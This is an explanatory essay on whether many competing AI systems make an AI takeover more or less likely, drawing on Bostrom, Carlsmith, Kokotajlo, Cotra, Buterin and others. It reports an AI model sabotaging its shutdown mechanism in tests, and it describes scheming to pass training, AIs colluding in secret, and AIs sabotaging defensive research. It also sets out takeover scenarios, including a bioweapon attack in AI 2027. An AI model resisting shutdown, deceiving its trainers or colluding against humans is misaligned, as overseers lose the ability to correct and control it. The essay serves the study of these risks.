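# Many Competing AI Systems and the Odds of an AI Takeover

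## What a takeover is, and what it means for AI power to be spread out

An AI takeover is an event or drawn-out process in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. None has happened. People study the possibility because several American companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms humans at most or all mental work, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes, and because nobody has a method that guarantees such a system will pursue what its makers intend. The AI industry has many companies, more than one state with an interest in the result, and huge numbers of copies of each system running at once, whereas writers on takeover have often pictured a single machine that outgrows everyone else. People disagree about whether having so many actors and systems makes a takeover harder, makes it easier, or only changes how it would happen,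 partly because they use the key words in different senses.

### Takeover, misalignment and scheming

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay from Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes how AI could take over without being superintelligent. A company trains one AI that can do whatever a person can do working from a computer. Training takes far more computing power than running, so the same hardware could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky estimates that this equals roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies earn money and do research for their owners. Meanwhile, they recruit human allies, who rent servers and buy property where nobody can easily shut the copies down. There they build enough robots and weapons to kill, enslave or confine everyone else. Karnofsky assumes that the copies want this and that they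 work together, and the scenario depends heavily on the second assumption.

Some bad outcomes fall outside the definition. If a dictator uses obedient AI to seize a country, that is not an AI takeover, because the dictator still controls the AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists that danger separately from the danger of AI acting on its own in *The Adolescence of Technology*. It is also not a takeover if people knowingly and willingly hand power to machines. Joe Carlsmith draws the same line in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where he is concerned with power that AI systems take from people who have lost control of them.

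A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers and users intend. Having a goal here means behaving as if steering towards something, and trying another route when the first one fails. It doesn't imply consciousness. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research tested whether AI models would allow a shutdown, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites this result in discussing unwanted goals that arise in AI systems. A model like o3 could not have taken over anything, because a takeover requires ability as well as misaligned goals.

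An AI is scheming if it behaves well in order to gain power later, for goals it hides. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, compares this to a politician who professes to care about a voter's pet issue. For example, a model might work out that it is in training and give every answer its trainers hope for, because models that pass get released and release brings influence. A model that flatters its graders only for the sake of a high score is misaligned and dishonest, but it is not scheming unless the score is a step towards power. Carlsmith put the odds of scheming at about one in four for a goal-directed, somewhat-better-than-human model that understands its own situation and was trained with the standard methods of the time. His definition also covers a model that behaves well so that *other* AIs gain power later.

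### One or many depends on what one counts

In a unipolar world, one AI system, or one group that controls AI, is stronger than all the others combined. In a multipolar world, several AI systems or groups hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the task of estimating which of these to expect. This task involves counting AIs, and it is not obvious what counts as one AI.

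Arbel and colleagues, who are interested in legal liability, describe a scenario set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude, speed up the home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service built on a GPT model, a cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents probes the router, and the Alexa that runs the house coordinates with all of them. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because one of these AIs routed traffic through a defence contractor's network. It is unclear how many AIs took part. There may have been eighteen Claudes plus the others, or the Claudes may count as one because the copies started out identical, or everything that worked on the router that morning may count as a single agent.

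They solve this by counting agents by their goals, and illustrate it with a pair of twins. Whenever Anna or Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as *either* of them gets her way, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes while Betty keeps committing them, so anyone who wants to deter them has to treat them as one agent.

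The same rule applies to takeovers. A thousand copies of one model that all work towards the same goal are one actor, however many computers they run on. Amodei describes powerful AI as millions of copies of one model that can work on unrelated tasks or join forces when needed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Like the people of a country, these copies could act together or split into factions.

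Identical copies need not share a goal in the relevant sense, though. A climber who wants to stand on top of Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend gets there, and a copy of an AI might want *itself* to succeed. There is little evidence on this. When Palisade's researchers told models that the computer held the only copy of them, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more, and o3 resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. But the results are at best suggestive, because they are reactions to the wording of a prompt and the second effect appeared only in o3.

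Whether AI power is spread out also depends on who controls the AIs. In *Superintelligence 7*, her notes on a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2014) observes that all the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without amounting to a single power, if different people around the world controlled different copies. She adds that control of new technologies is usually spread out in this way.

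So the same world can be counted in several ways. Suppose two states are each home to three developers, and each developer runs a million copies of its own model. There are then six million copies, six models, six developers and two states. If the states take control of their developers, the number that matters is probably two. If similar training gives all six models the same hidden goal, and they can act on it together, the number might be one. That last case is more likely under correlated misalignment, where several AI systems are misaligned for the same reason and their failures are therefore not independent. It isn't guaranteed, since six systems with the same flaw could each seek power for itself. An outside observer may not be able to tell which case holds, because two AIs can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

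### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

A decisive strategic advantage, roughly as Bostrom's book uses the term according to Grace's summary, is a lead in technology and resources large enough to dominate the whole world. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that the holder can get its way indefinitely, across every lever of power. Under either definition, the advantage is relative to particular rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that very advanced AI might confer it over rivals who have only today's systems, but not over rivals who are just slightly behind.

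There is no clear historical example. In the discussion below Grace's notes, one reader proposed the United States in the first year of the atomic bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few cities.

Whoever holds such an advantage may or may not use it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the obvious use, in which the first actor to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) stops every other AI programme by threat or force and so makes its position permanent. The result would be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain,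 including taxation and territory.

That covers much more than conquest by a machine. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligence that hardly anyone noticed from day to day would all be singletons. Bostrom also includes a singleton that forms because all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures come to hold the same values, which again means counting by goals. He thought life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and held that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

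A singleton is not the same as a takeover, because humans could run a singleton, and several AIs could push humans aside without any one of them controlling the others. A singleton is also a stricter idea than a unipolar world, where weaker independent powers may survive as long as the strongest outweighs them all.

### Fast or slow is a separate question

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Discussions of a dramatic takeoff tend to run several ideas together, and Carlsmith pulls apart five of them:

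- Fast takeoff: the passage takes very little time.
- Discontinuous takeoff: it goes much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted.
- Concentrated takeoff: it leaves one actor or group, possibly a misaligned AI itself, with far more powerful AI than anyone else has.
- Intelligence explosion: AI speeds up AI research, and the feedback produces explosive growth for at least a while.
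- Recursive self-improvement: one particular system improves itself, then uses its better abilities to improve itself again.

Only concentration is about how many actors end up ahead. A takeoff can be fast and still continue earlier trends, with many actors keeping pace with one another. It can also be fast without AI contributing to AI research. For instance, new software might suddenly make use of a large stock of existing computers. Carlsmith thinks all five would affect the danger, but that the danger could be serious without any of them.

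A faster takeoff can concentrate AI power by widening the leading project's advantage over the second most advanced one. The size of that advantage also depends on the lag, which is how far the second project trails the first in time. Suppose that capability, on some scale, doubles at a steady rate. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2 raised to the power of (lag ÷ doubling time). With a lag of three months, the leader is about 19 percent ahead if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. If the lag is close to zero, the factor stays close to one even when capability grows quickly.

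CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, treats speed and concentration as separate axes for this sort of reason. All four combinations are possible:

| | One actor ends up far ahead | Several actors stay close together |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | The runner-up has begun its own takeoff, but is still far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence (a case from Bostrom's book, in Grace's summary) | Two rival companies release superintelligent systems two months apart, and second-tier firms follow within the year (CFG's "Take-off" scenario) |
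| **Slow takeoff** | One project grows somewhat faster than the others for years on end, or a state takes over the leading projects | Developers sell or lease their technology, and it spreads around the world as most technologies have |

People forget that takeoff could be slow and AI power could still end up concentrated. A gradual takeoff gives rivals time to catch up, but it also gives governments and large firms time to buy or absorb them.

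### Where the number of AIs enters the argument

Carlsmith breaks the case for worry into six conditions and gives each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. First, by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that can also make plans and understand what power would do for them. Second, there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. Third, it is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would seek it but still look attractive enough to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with high impact, for which he suggests a yardstick of more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Sixth, this disempowerment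 is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The number of powerful actors matters most at the second-to-last step, which is whether misaligned systems that seek power succeed in gaining it. That depends on how capable they are and what opposition they meet. Humans equipped with AI that behaves as intended might oppose them, and misaligned AIs with other goals could hinder or help them. The number of actors also matters at an earlier step, because the more developers are able to build dangerous systems, the more likely it is that at least one will be careless or reckless enough to deploy one.

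Many AIs can disempower humanity as surely as one can, because what matters is whether humans are excluded from power. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees today. No single human or institution rules the world, and people constantly compete and quarrel, yet chimpanzees have no say in any of it. He considers the human position tenuous in any world where nearly all of the most capable AIs seek power in misaligned ways and also drive most scientific and economic growth.

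The comparison is limited because, as Carlsmith says of a related argument, chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, while people will shape much about the AIs they build. Some of those AIs may also side with humans, an advantage the chimpanzees lacked.

One ending of CFG's "Take-off" scenario describes a multipolar takeover. Most of the world's advanced AIs turn out to be misaligned, each in its own way. They fear mutual destruction if they fight, so they negotiate in secret for months and agree to build a common successor that will pursue a weighted compromise of their goals. Humans get protected zones with a total area the size of North America, because a few of the AIs still have some sympathy for them. The scenario is fiction and shows only that the story is coherent, but it illustrates how a world can be multipolar at the moment of takeover and unipolar soon after.

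Opinions differ on how common such an outcome would be. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that even if several transformative AIs appeared at once, one might eventually dominate, and that a lasting balance among them would also be bad for human power and resources. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humanity is safer with many superintelligences than with one.

These judgements rest on four views of what would happen if there were many powerful AIs. The first is that the starting number hardly matters, because a single system or project will pull ahead and win. The second is that there will be a balance of power, in which enough rival AIs and humans oppose any would-be ruler to make it fail. The third is that the rival AIs will form a coalition, a group that acts together for a shared end, and fall into collusion, which is cooperation among AI systems against the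 interests of the humans they serve. The fourth is that, even with no single winner and no collusion, competition among companies, states and AIs will lead people to give up one decision after another until they no longer decide anything that matters.

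## The view that one system or project will pull ahead and win

People who hold this view expect competition among AI projects to be temporary. They think many projects may begin the takeoff, but one will finish so far ahead that it can overrule all the others. If that project's AI is misaligned and its makers lose control of it, that single system takes over, and the other projects' AIs are too weak to stop it. The argument was first made about fast takeoffs, and later writers tried to extend it to slow ones.

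### Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and lag

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the usual lag between competitors. He looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union got the fission bomb about four years after the United States, and missiles with several independently aimed warheads about five years after. The United States launched its first satellite about four months after the Soviet Union, and its first person into space one month after. Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of such projects.

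If a takeoff lasts hours or days, the first project to start will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and perhaps none will have an overwhelming lead. Takeoffs that last months or years are harder to judge, because two projects' takeoffs can overlap and one project can still win outright.

Bostrom's example of this has two milestones. The crossover is the point after which the AI's own work does more to improve it than everyone else's work does. Strong superintelligence is intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before the runner-up. The leader passes the crossover in month 9 and finishes in month 12. The runner-up,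 which started in month 6, won't reach the crossover until month 15. When the leader finishes, the runner-up is six months into its own twelve-month takeoff and still relies mostly on human researchers. Bostrom thinks the leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage and could make it permanent by disabling the other projects, although whether it could do this in time depends on more than the length of its lead.

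The example works because the last stretch is so quick. Bostrom describes the speed of improvement with a rough formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Growth then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be fairly low around human level, but admits that nobody knows the shape of the curve there. Grace pointed out in the discussion below her notes that before the crossover, most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

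Bostrom grants that followers normally catch up by copying, but he thinks copying may stop working once the gap gets too big, for instance because the leader's new methods may not work on the follower's older technology. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company, because its parts need not have preferences of their own and it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on self-improvement

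This leaves open how strong the feedback after the crossover would be. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, disagreed about this in blog posts replying to each other in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly improving itself far beyond human level.

In the post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky explained his side with an analogy to bonds. If an investor spends the interest, the total earned grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the investor uses it to buy more bonds, the total grows in proportion to its size, dy/dt = my, and so exponentially, as e^(mt). Human research already compounds, since knowledge helps people find more knowledge, but the brains that do the research stay the same. An AI that rewrote its own way of thinking would improve the researcher too. Yudkowsky expected such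 a loop either to fizzle out, because improvements failed to produce further improvements, or to explode. For it to run at a speed that humans could comfortably follow, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

One reader objected that the equation doesn't divide growth into slow and fast, because the growth rate m can take any value. Yudkowsky didn't believe that mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, so his claim rests on a judgement about how narrow the middle ground is. Compounding alone also doesn't determine who wins, because the size of the leader's advantage still depends on how much both AIs improve during the lag.

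Hanson doubted that a small team could get so far ahead on its own. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good at improving one another. UberTool keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could show the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never took over any industry, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that an effective tool requires thousands of small insights in addition to a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

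Hanson also listed factors that widen or narrow the leading competitor's advantage. Leads grow when early wins bring in resources for later ones, or when success depends on a few crucial design choices. They shrink when competitors buy from one another, share standards and leak information. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, but no single group of farmers or industrialists did anything similar. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily by then. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He believed this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson replied that he couldn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

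Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence now than it was in 2008. His tools only helped people think, whereas AI that can replace researchers might supply the large community itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans. A developer with enough computers could produce the thousands of small insights in-house. But rivals with enough computers could do the same, and Hanson's point about leaks applies to all of them.

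### Could one project win a slow takeoff?

Many people who reject Yudkowsky's view expect AI to transform the world over several years, with progress spread across many companies and countries. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that premise and argued that one project might win anyway. He borrowed a slogan from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

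Kokotajlo believes that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, and he guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the whole world of 1910. He says he is no historian, but if these impressions are right, a 30-year lead was enough for world domination in the industrial age. Nobody ever had a lead that long. If technology moved 10 times as fast, however, a 3-year lead would be enough, and at 100 times as fast, about four months would be. Leads of that size are common, and Kokotajlo put the chance that a slow takeoff would give one project a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

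Kokotajlo answered the usual objection, that no project can out-invent the rest of the world combined, by arguing that the leader doesn't have to. If each project can either publish its discoveries or hoard them, the leader can use everything that anyone publishes as well as its own secrets, so it can stay ahead of every rival even if the others together discover far more. He thought a project could keep this up for a few years. Spying and leaking depend on people, who won't become 10 to 100 times faster at either, and the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its bomb despite having spies in the Manhattan Project. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its secrets to survive, since the AI company DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year of its parent company's money.

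Kokotajlo's illustration is less favourable to his argument than he thought. The leader starts a year ahead and leaks cut this to six months, which he equates with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But half a year multiplied by 10 to 100 is 5 to 50 years, and his 30-year benchmark lies in the upper half of that range.

A few months later Kokotajlo found a bigger mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had mixed up two measures of a lead, the number of ideas that the leader has and the runner-up lacks, and the time the runner-up will take to get to where the leader is now. If the leader has 30 secret ideas and the runner-up gains 10 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. Suppose AI then speeds up research everywhere, and the runner-up gains 100 ideas a year, most of them from public sources. If the leader still has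 30 secrets, its lead has shrunk to less than four months. It would need 300 to remain three years ahead.

Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Likewise, if each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the leader's advantage in ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same. Public discoveries are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90 percent of the first car's acceleration. With this wind, the distance between the cars still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks sharply.

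This undoes most of the original argument. Faster progress shortens the lead a project needs from 30 years to 3 or less, but when that progress is shared, it shortens the project's existing lead in the same way. A project that began with three years' worth of secrets, measured at the old pace, still has about that much and needs about 30 years' worth. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. In the discussion below the review, he said that his corrected argument supports nearly the opposite conclusion, since a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread.

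Kokotajlo still thinks that doing about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive strategic advantage. He gives no calculation for the figure, so it is best read as an informed guess. He also thinks such an advantage is probably more likely with AI than in earlier technological revolutions, because spying and leaks won't speed up as much as AI research will.

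A project's small size is another obstacle to its pulling ahead of everyone else. Christiano argued in 2014, in the discussion below Grace's notes, that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He allowed one exception. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might find itself with 90 percent of them. He thought this was unlikely, and that others could make it even less likely by anticipating it.

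### When AI does the AI research

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that something close to Christiano's exception could happen. She notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years, so customers can more or less swap one company's model for another's. But once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same gap in time becomes a far larger gap in ability. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months when AI matches human researchers would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

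In Kokotajlo's comparison, these are the two cars on a windless day. Cotra's argument requires the gap in time to stay constant while every company accelerates, which will happen only if each company's speed comes mainly from its own AI and its own secrets. If the companies continue to learn from one another's publications, products and former employees, the gap in time will shrink too. The two arguments are compatible, and the disagreement is about how much of the relevant research stays private. Companies have a reason to keep more of it private as its value rises.

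Cotra warns that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already need it to find and fix security holes as fast as other AI can discover them, and she expects police forces and armies to end up in the same position. If one company's system is far better than all the others, only that system can protect people from it. The company could sell it to the government, which would then depend on a supplier it couldn't check, or keep it and develop weapons that threaten even the US military. Cotra considers this precarious even if the AI does exactly what the company wants. If the AI is misaligned, it would hold this power instead of the company.

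Keeping several companies level would prevent this, but Cotra argues that companies in a tighter race have less time to make their systems safe. One of her alternatives is to make companies sell any model they use internally. This would also let rivals do research with the leader's best AI, which would help them keep up.

The same reasoning applies between countries. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers what would happen to China if the United States reached superintelligence first, and finds that a one-week lead would not by itself decide the outcome. If Chinese AI stayed nearly as good throughout, China would probably keep its power. The risk to China is that a small lead grows rapidly after one side automates its research.

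### A lead that grows through the economy

A lead might also become permanent through ordinary investment. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models two rival blocs, a leader and a follower, and asks when the leader's head start grows instead of fading. He tracks the gap in the quality of their AI (x), the gap in how widely they use it (z) and the gap in hardware. While hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has worn off, the core of the model is two equations:

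dx/dt = λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z

Here β measures how much using a bloc's AI improves it, and ρ measures how much those improvements increase its use. λ₁ and λ₂ describe how each gap would change by itself. Each is negative if its gap tends to close, for example because the follower copies the leader. When both are negative, the gaps shrink to nothing if βρ is smaller than λ₁λ₂ and grow without limit if it is larger. In what Sytsma calls a "scaling wall", βρ is 0.005 and λ₁λ₂ is 0.0625, so the follower catches up. In his "development flywheel", βρ is 0.81 and λ₁λ₂ is 0.04, so the leader pulls away even though its technology spreads quickly. A positive λ₁ represents an intelligence explosion, in which case the gap always grows.

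Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap between leader and follower tended to close in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap grew more slowly. A longer head start made very large gaps more common but had little effect on how often the gap grew. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent, while the share in which the follower caught up stayed close to 20 percent.

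These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, which built an intelligence explosion into about five-eighths of the runs. Such runs made up 96 percent of those that ended in a hundredfold gap. In the other 4 percent, the leader won without an explosion, nearly always by spending its extra income on hardware that the follower couldn't afford.

The model is more informative about when a follower can still act. Sytsma let the follower respond with measures such as tight controls on advanced chips once the leader was five times richer. The strongest package of measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one. Acting earlier helped, but the strongest package still prevented only about a quarter of the gaps that an intelligence explosion would have produced.

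The model has two large omissions on the question of takeover. It assumes that AI does what its operators want, and it has only two blocs, so third parties can't join forces against the leader. Sytsma also warns that being far richer does not let a country force others to obey. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's but still can't dictate to Russia on matters Russia considers vital.

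### Nuclear weapons as a limit on the leader

That comparison comes from Sam Winter-Levy, who works on AI and nuclear deterrence with Nikita Lalwani at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed them both for 80,000 Hours in November 2025. They argue that a country can't fully impose its will on a rival, however good its AI, while that rival has a second-strike capability, meaning it could absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one.

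Lalwani describes three ways to remove an enemy's ability to retaliate. The attacker could destroy every enemy weapon at once, cut the communications through which leaders order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliatory strike. AI could help with each. For example, it might find mobile missile launchers by searching more satellite images than human analysts can get through. The defender can respond with cheap measures such as decoys, netting over roads and faster vehicles.

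Submarines are harder to find because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they make very little noise. The attacker would have to find all of them at once, since a single survivor may carry as many as 200 warheads. No one can rehearse such an attack on the real target. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a president would risk the country on an AI's assurance that it had found every target. They think an attack on communications is the most plausible route, because digital networks are easier to reach than a bunker 700 metres underground.

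Others expect superintelligence to overcome these obstacles. In "The Free World Must Prevail," part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that it will give a decisive military advantage, comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy allows that AI might invent detection methods that nobody can foresee. He also accepts that a fast takeoff could create dangerous periods when AI improves more quickly than rivals can adapt. Rivals might not even notice, because satellites can't photograph a sudden improvement in how a country analyses the intelligence it already has. But he expects some limits to remain even then, because AI can't change how sound travels through water and armed forces take a long time to test and adopt anything new.

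Those institutional limits protect against a state more than against a misaligned AI. Winter-Levy points out that the United States didn't use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders feared another war and thought the public wouldn't accept it. An AI might have neither concern. In a comment on Grace's notes, a reader called Larks added that the United States would probably have refused a 50-50 gamble between world domination and destruction, but an AI that didn't mind risk might take it. However, an AI that still depended on human power stations and chip factories would lose them in a nuclear war too.

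An AI might also avoid the confrontation by taking over a government from within. Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he didn't believe that a company could. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo answers that he imagines a company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, not going to war with it. The company's own AIs would already have taken over the company. Nuclear deterrence does nothing to prevent this, because it works between states. An AI that succeeded would have the American arsenal, but it would still face the submarines of the other nuclear powers. To overcome those, it would need either the perfect first strike that Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt, or help from the AI systems that Cotra expects every country's military to depend on.

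## The view that rival AIs and humans would hold any one system in check

On this view, armies, companies and private users would have AI nearly as good as any attacker's, so an attempted takeover would fail. The attacker might foresee this and never try. A balance of power can work with nobody in charge. Europe, for example, had no common government when a coalition of states defeated Napoleon. But the view depends on several claims, each of which can be false independently of the others. The first is that defenders will improve along with attackers.

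### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, defenders make little difference. In the worse of its two endings, an American company called OpenBrain builds misaligned AI that it believes is safe, and a system called Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They infect almost everyone unnoticed. A chemical spray then triggers them, killing most people within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

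Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that one AI's abilities grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's stay about the same. Yet in the same scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors by then.

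Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, instant tests that let infected people know to stay at home by a factor of 3, and simple boosts to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, and his overall range is 10 to 20. An outbreak dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 people where nobody is immune, so a factor of 18 would just about stop it, but a factor of 10 would not. An attacker might also design a pathogen that spreads more easily than measles. Buterin therefore wants equipment that constantly monitors the environment for new viruses, because standard tests detect only known ones.

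These measures wouldn't stop mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). Buterin accepts that a biological war against AI would be extremely dangerous, but his argument doesn't require humans to win it. An AI that already has a powerful position has a reason not to risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part, though this reason doesn't apply to an AI with nothing to lose.

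The defences also require that the leading AI doesn't control all the police and armies, can't hack everyone else's systems at once, and can't talk people out of defending themselves. Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not hold. Governments may choose local and open-source security systems, or they may all come to depend on one supplier.

Buterin expects defenders to win against hackers in the long run. If only the attacker has a superhuman bug-finder, it will find plenty of bugs. If everyone has one, developers will run it before they release their software, and attackers will have nothing left to find. Buterin supports this with falling bug rates in carefully made software, although he took the trend from a survey that an AI model compiled. He expects some bugs to survive, because people's intentions are hard to specify and nobody will bother to perfect unimportant programs.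 But he thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. AI 2027 has 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If even they couldn't write secure code, Buterin says, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario describes.

He proposes countering superhuman persuasion with AI that runs on people's own devices and is loyal to its users. A person alone might lose an argument with a superintelligent persuader, but could resist with help from a slightly weaker AI that points out the tricks. A Taiwanese app already checks messages this way on the user's phone. If everything important happens within a few years, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and some programmers to have such help.

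Buterin concludes that defence is unrealistic only if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. Helping a well-meaning developer win the race could therefore remove the best protection against that developer's mistakes. He still favours slowing AI down, ideally through a treaty on the most advanced chips, but he wants AI to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power.

### Who would build the defences?

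The 100 million copies belong to the attacker, so they might be able to write secure code but choose not to. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, makes a similar point about all the defences. In the bad ending, nobody works out in time how to make AI loyal to anyone, so there is no loyal AI to put on people's phones. He imagines the leading companies buying, joining or crushing their competitors during 2028. After that, nearly all new technology comes from misaligned AIs working together, and no second-strongest AI is left on the human side to install the lamps.

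Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explained in the discussion below the post how the defences would fail. The allied AIs could fail to invent any defence that threatened to stop the takeover, or could supply a poor version. He wasn't sure that even hundreds of leading companies would help, because they would all train AI on similar data with similar methods.

Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, asked whether the AIs could hold back so much without anyone noticing. He suggested that OpenBrain's employees, who don't want to die, could ask human experts and their AI separately for the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI to stop. Kokotajlo thought the evidence would never be clear enough. He compared this to OpenAI today, saying that outside experts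 could list ten things the company should do to avoid amassing unaccountable power. He guessed that it might be doing none of them, and that hardly anyone would take this as proof of bad intentions.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found the comparison too pessimistic. He thought a company has about as much influence over its AIs as the US government and most of civil society would have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo granted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and worried about China and competitors instead. The defences may therefore depend on whether a developer becomes suspicious before it has proof.

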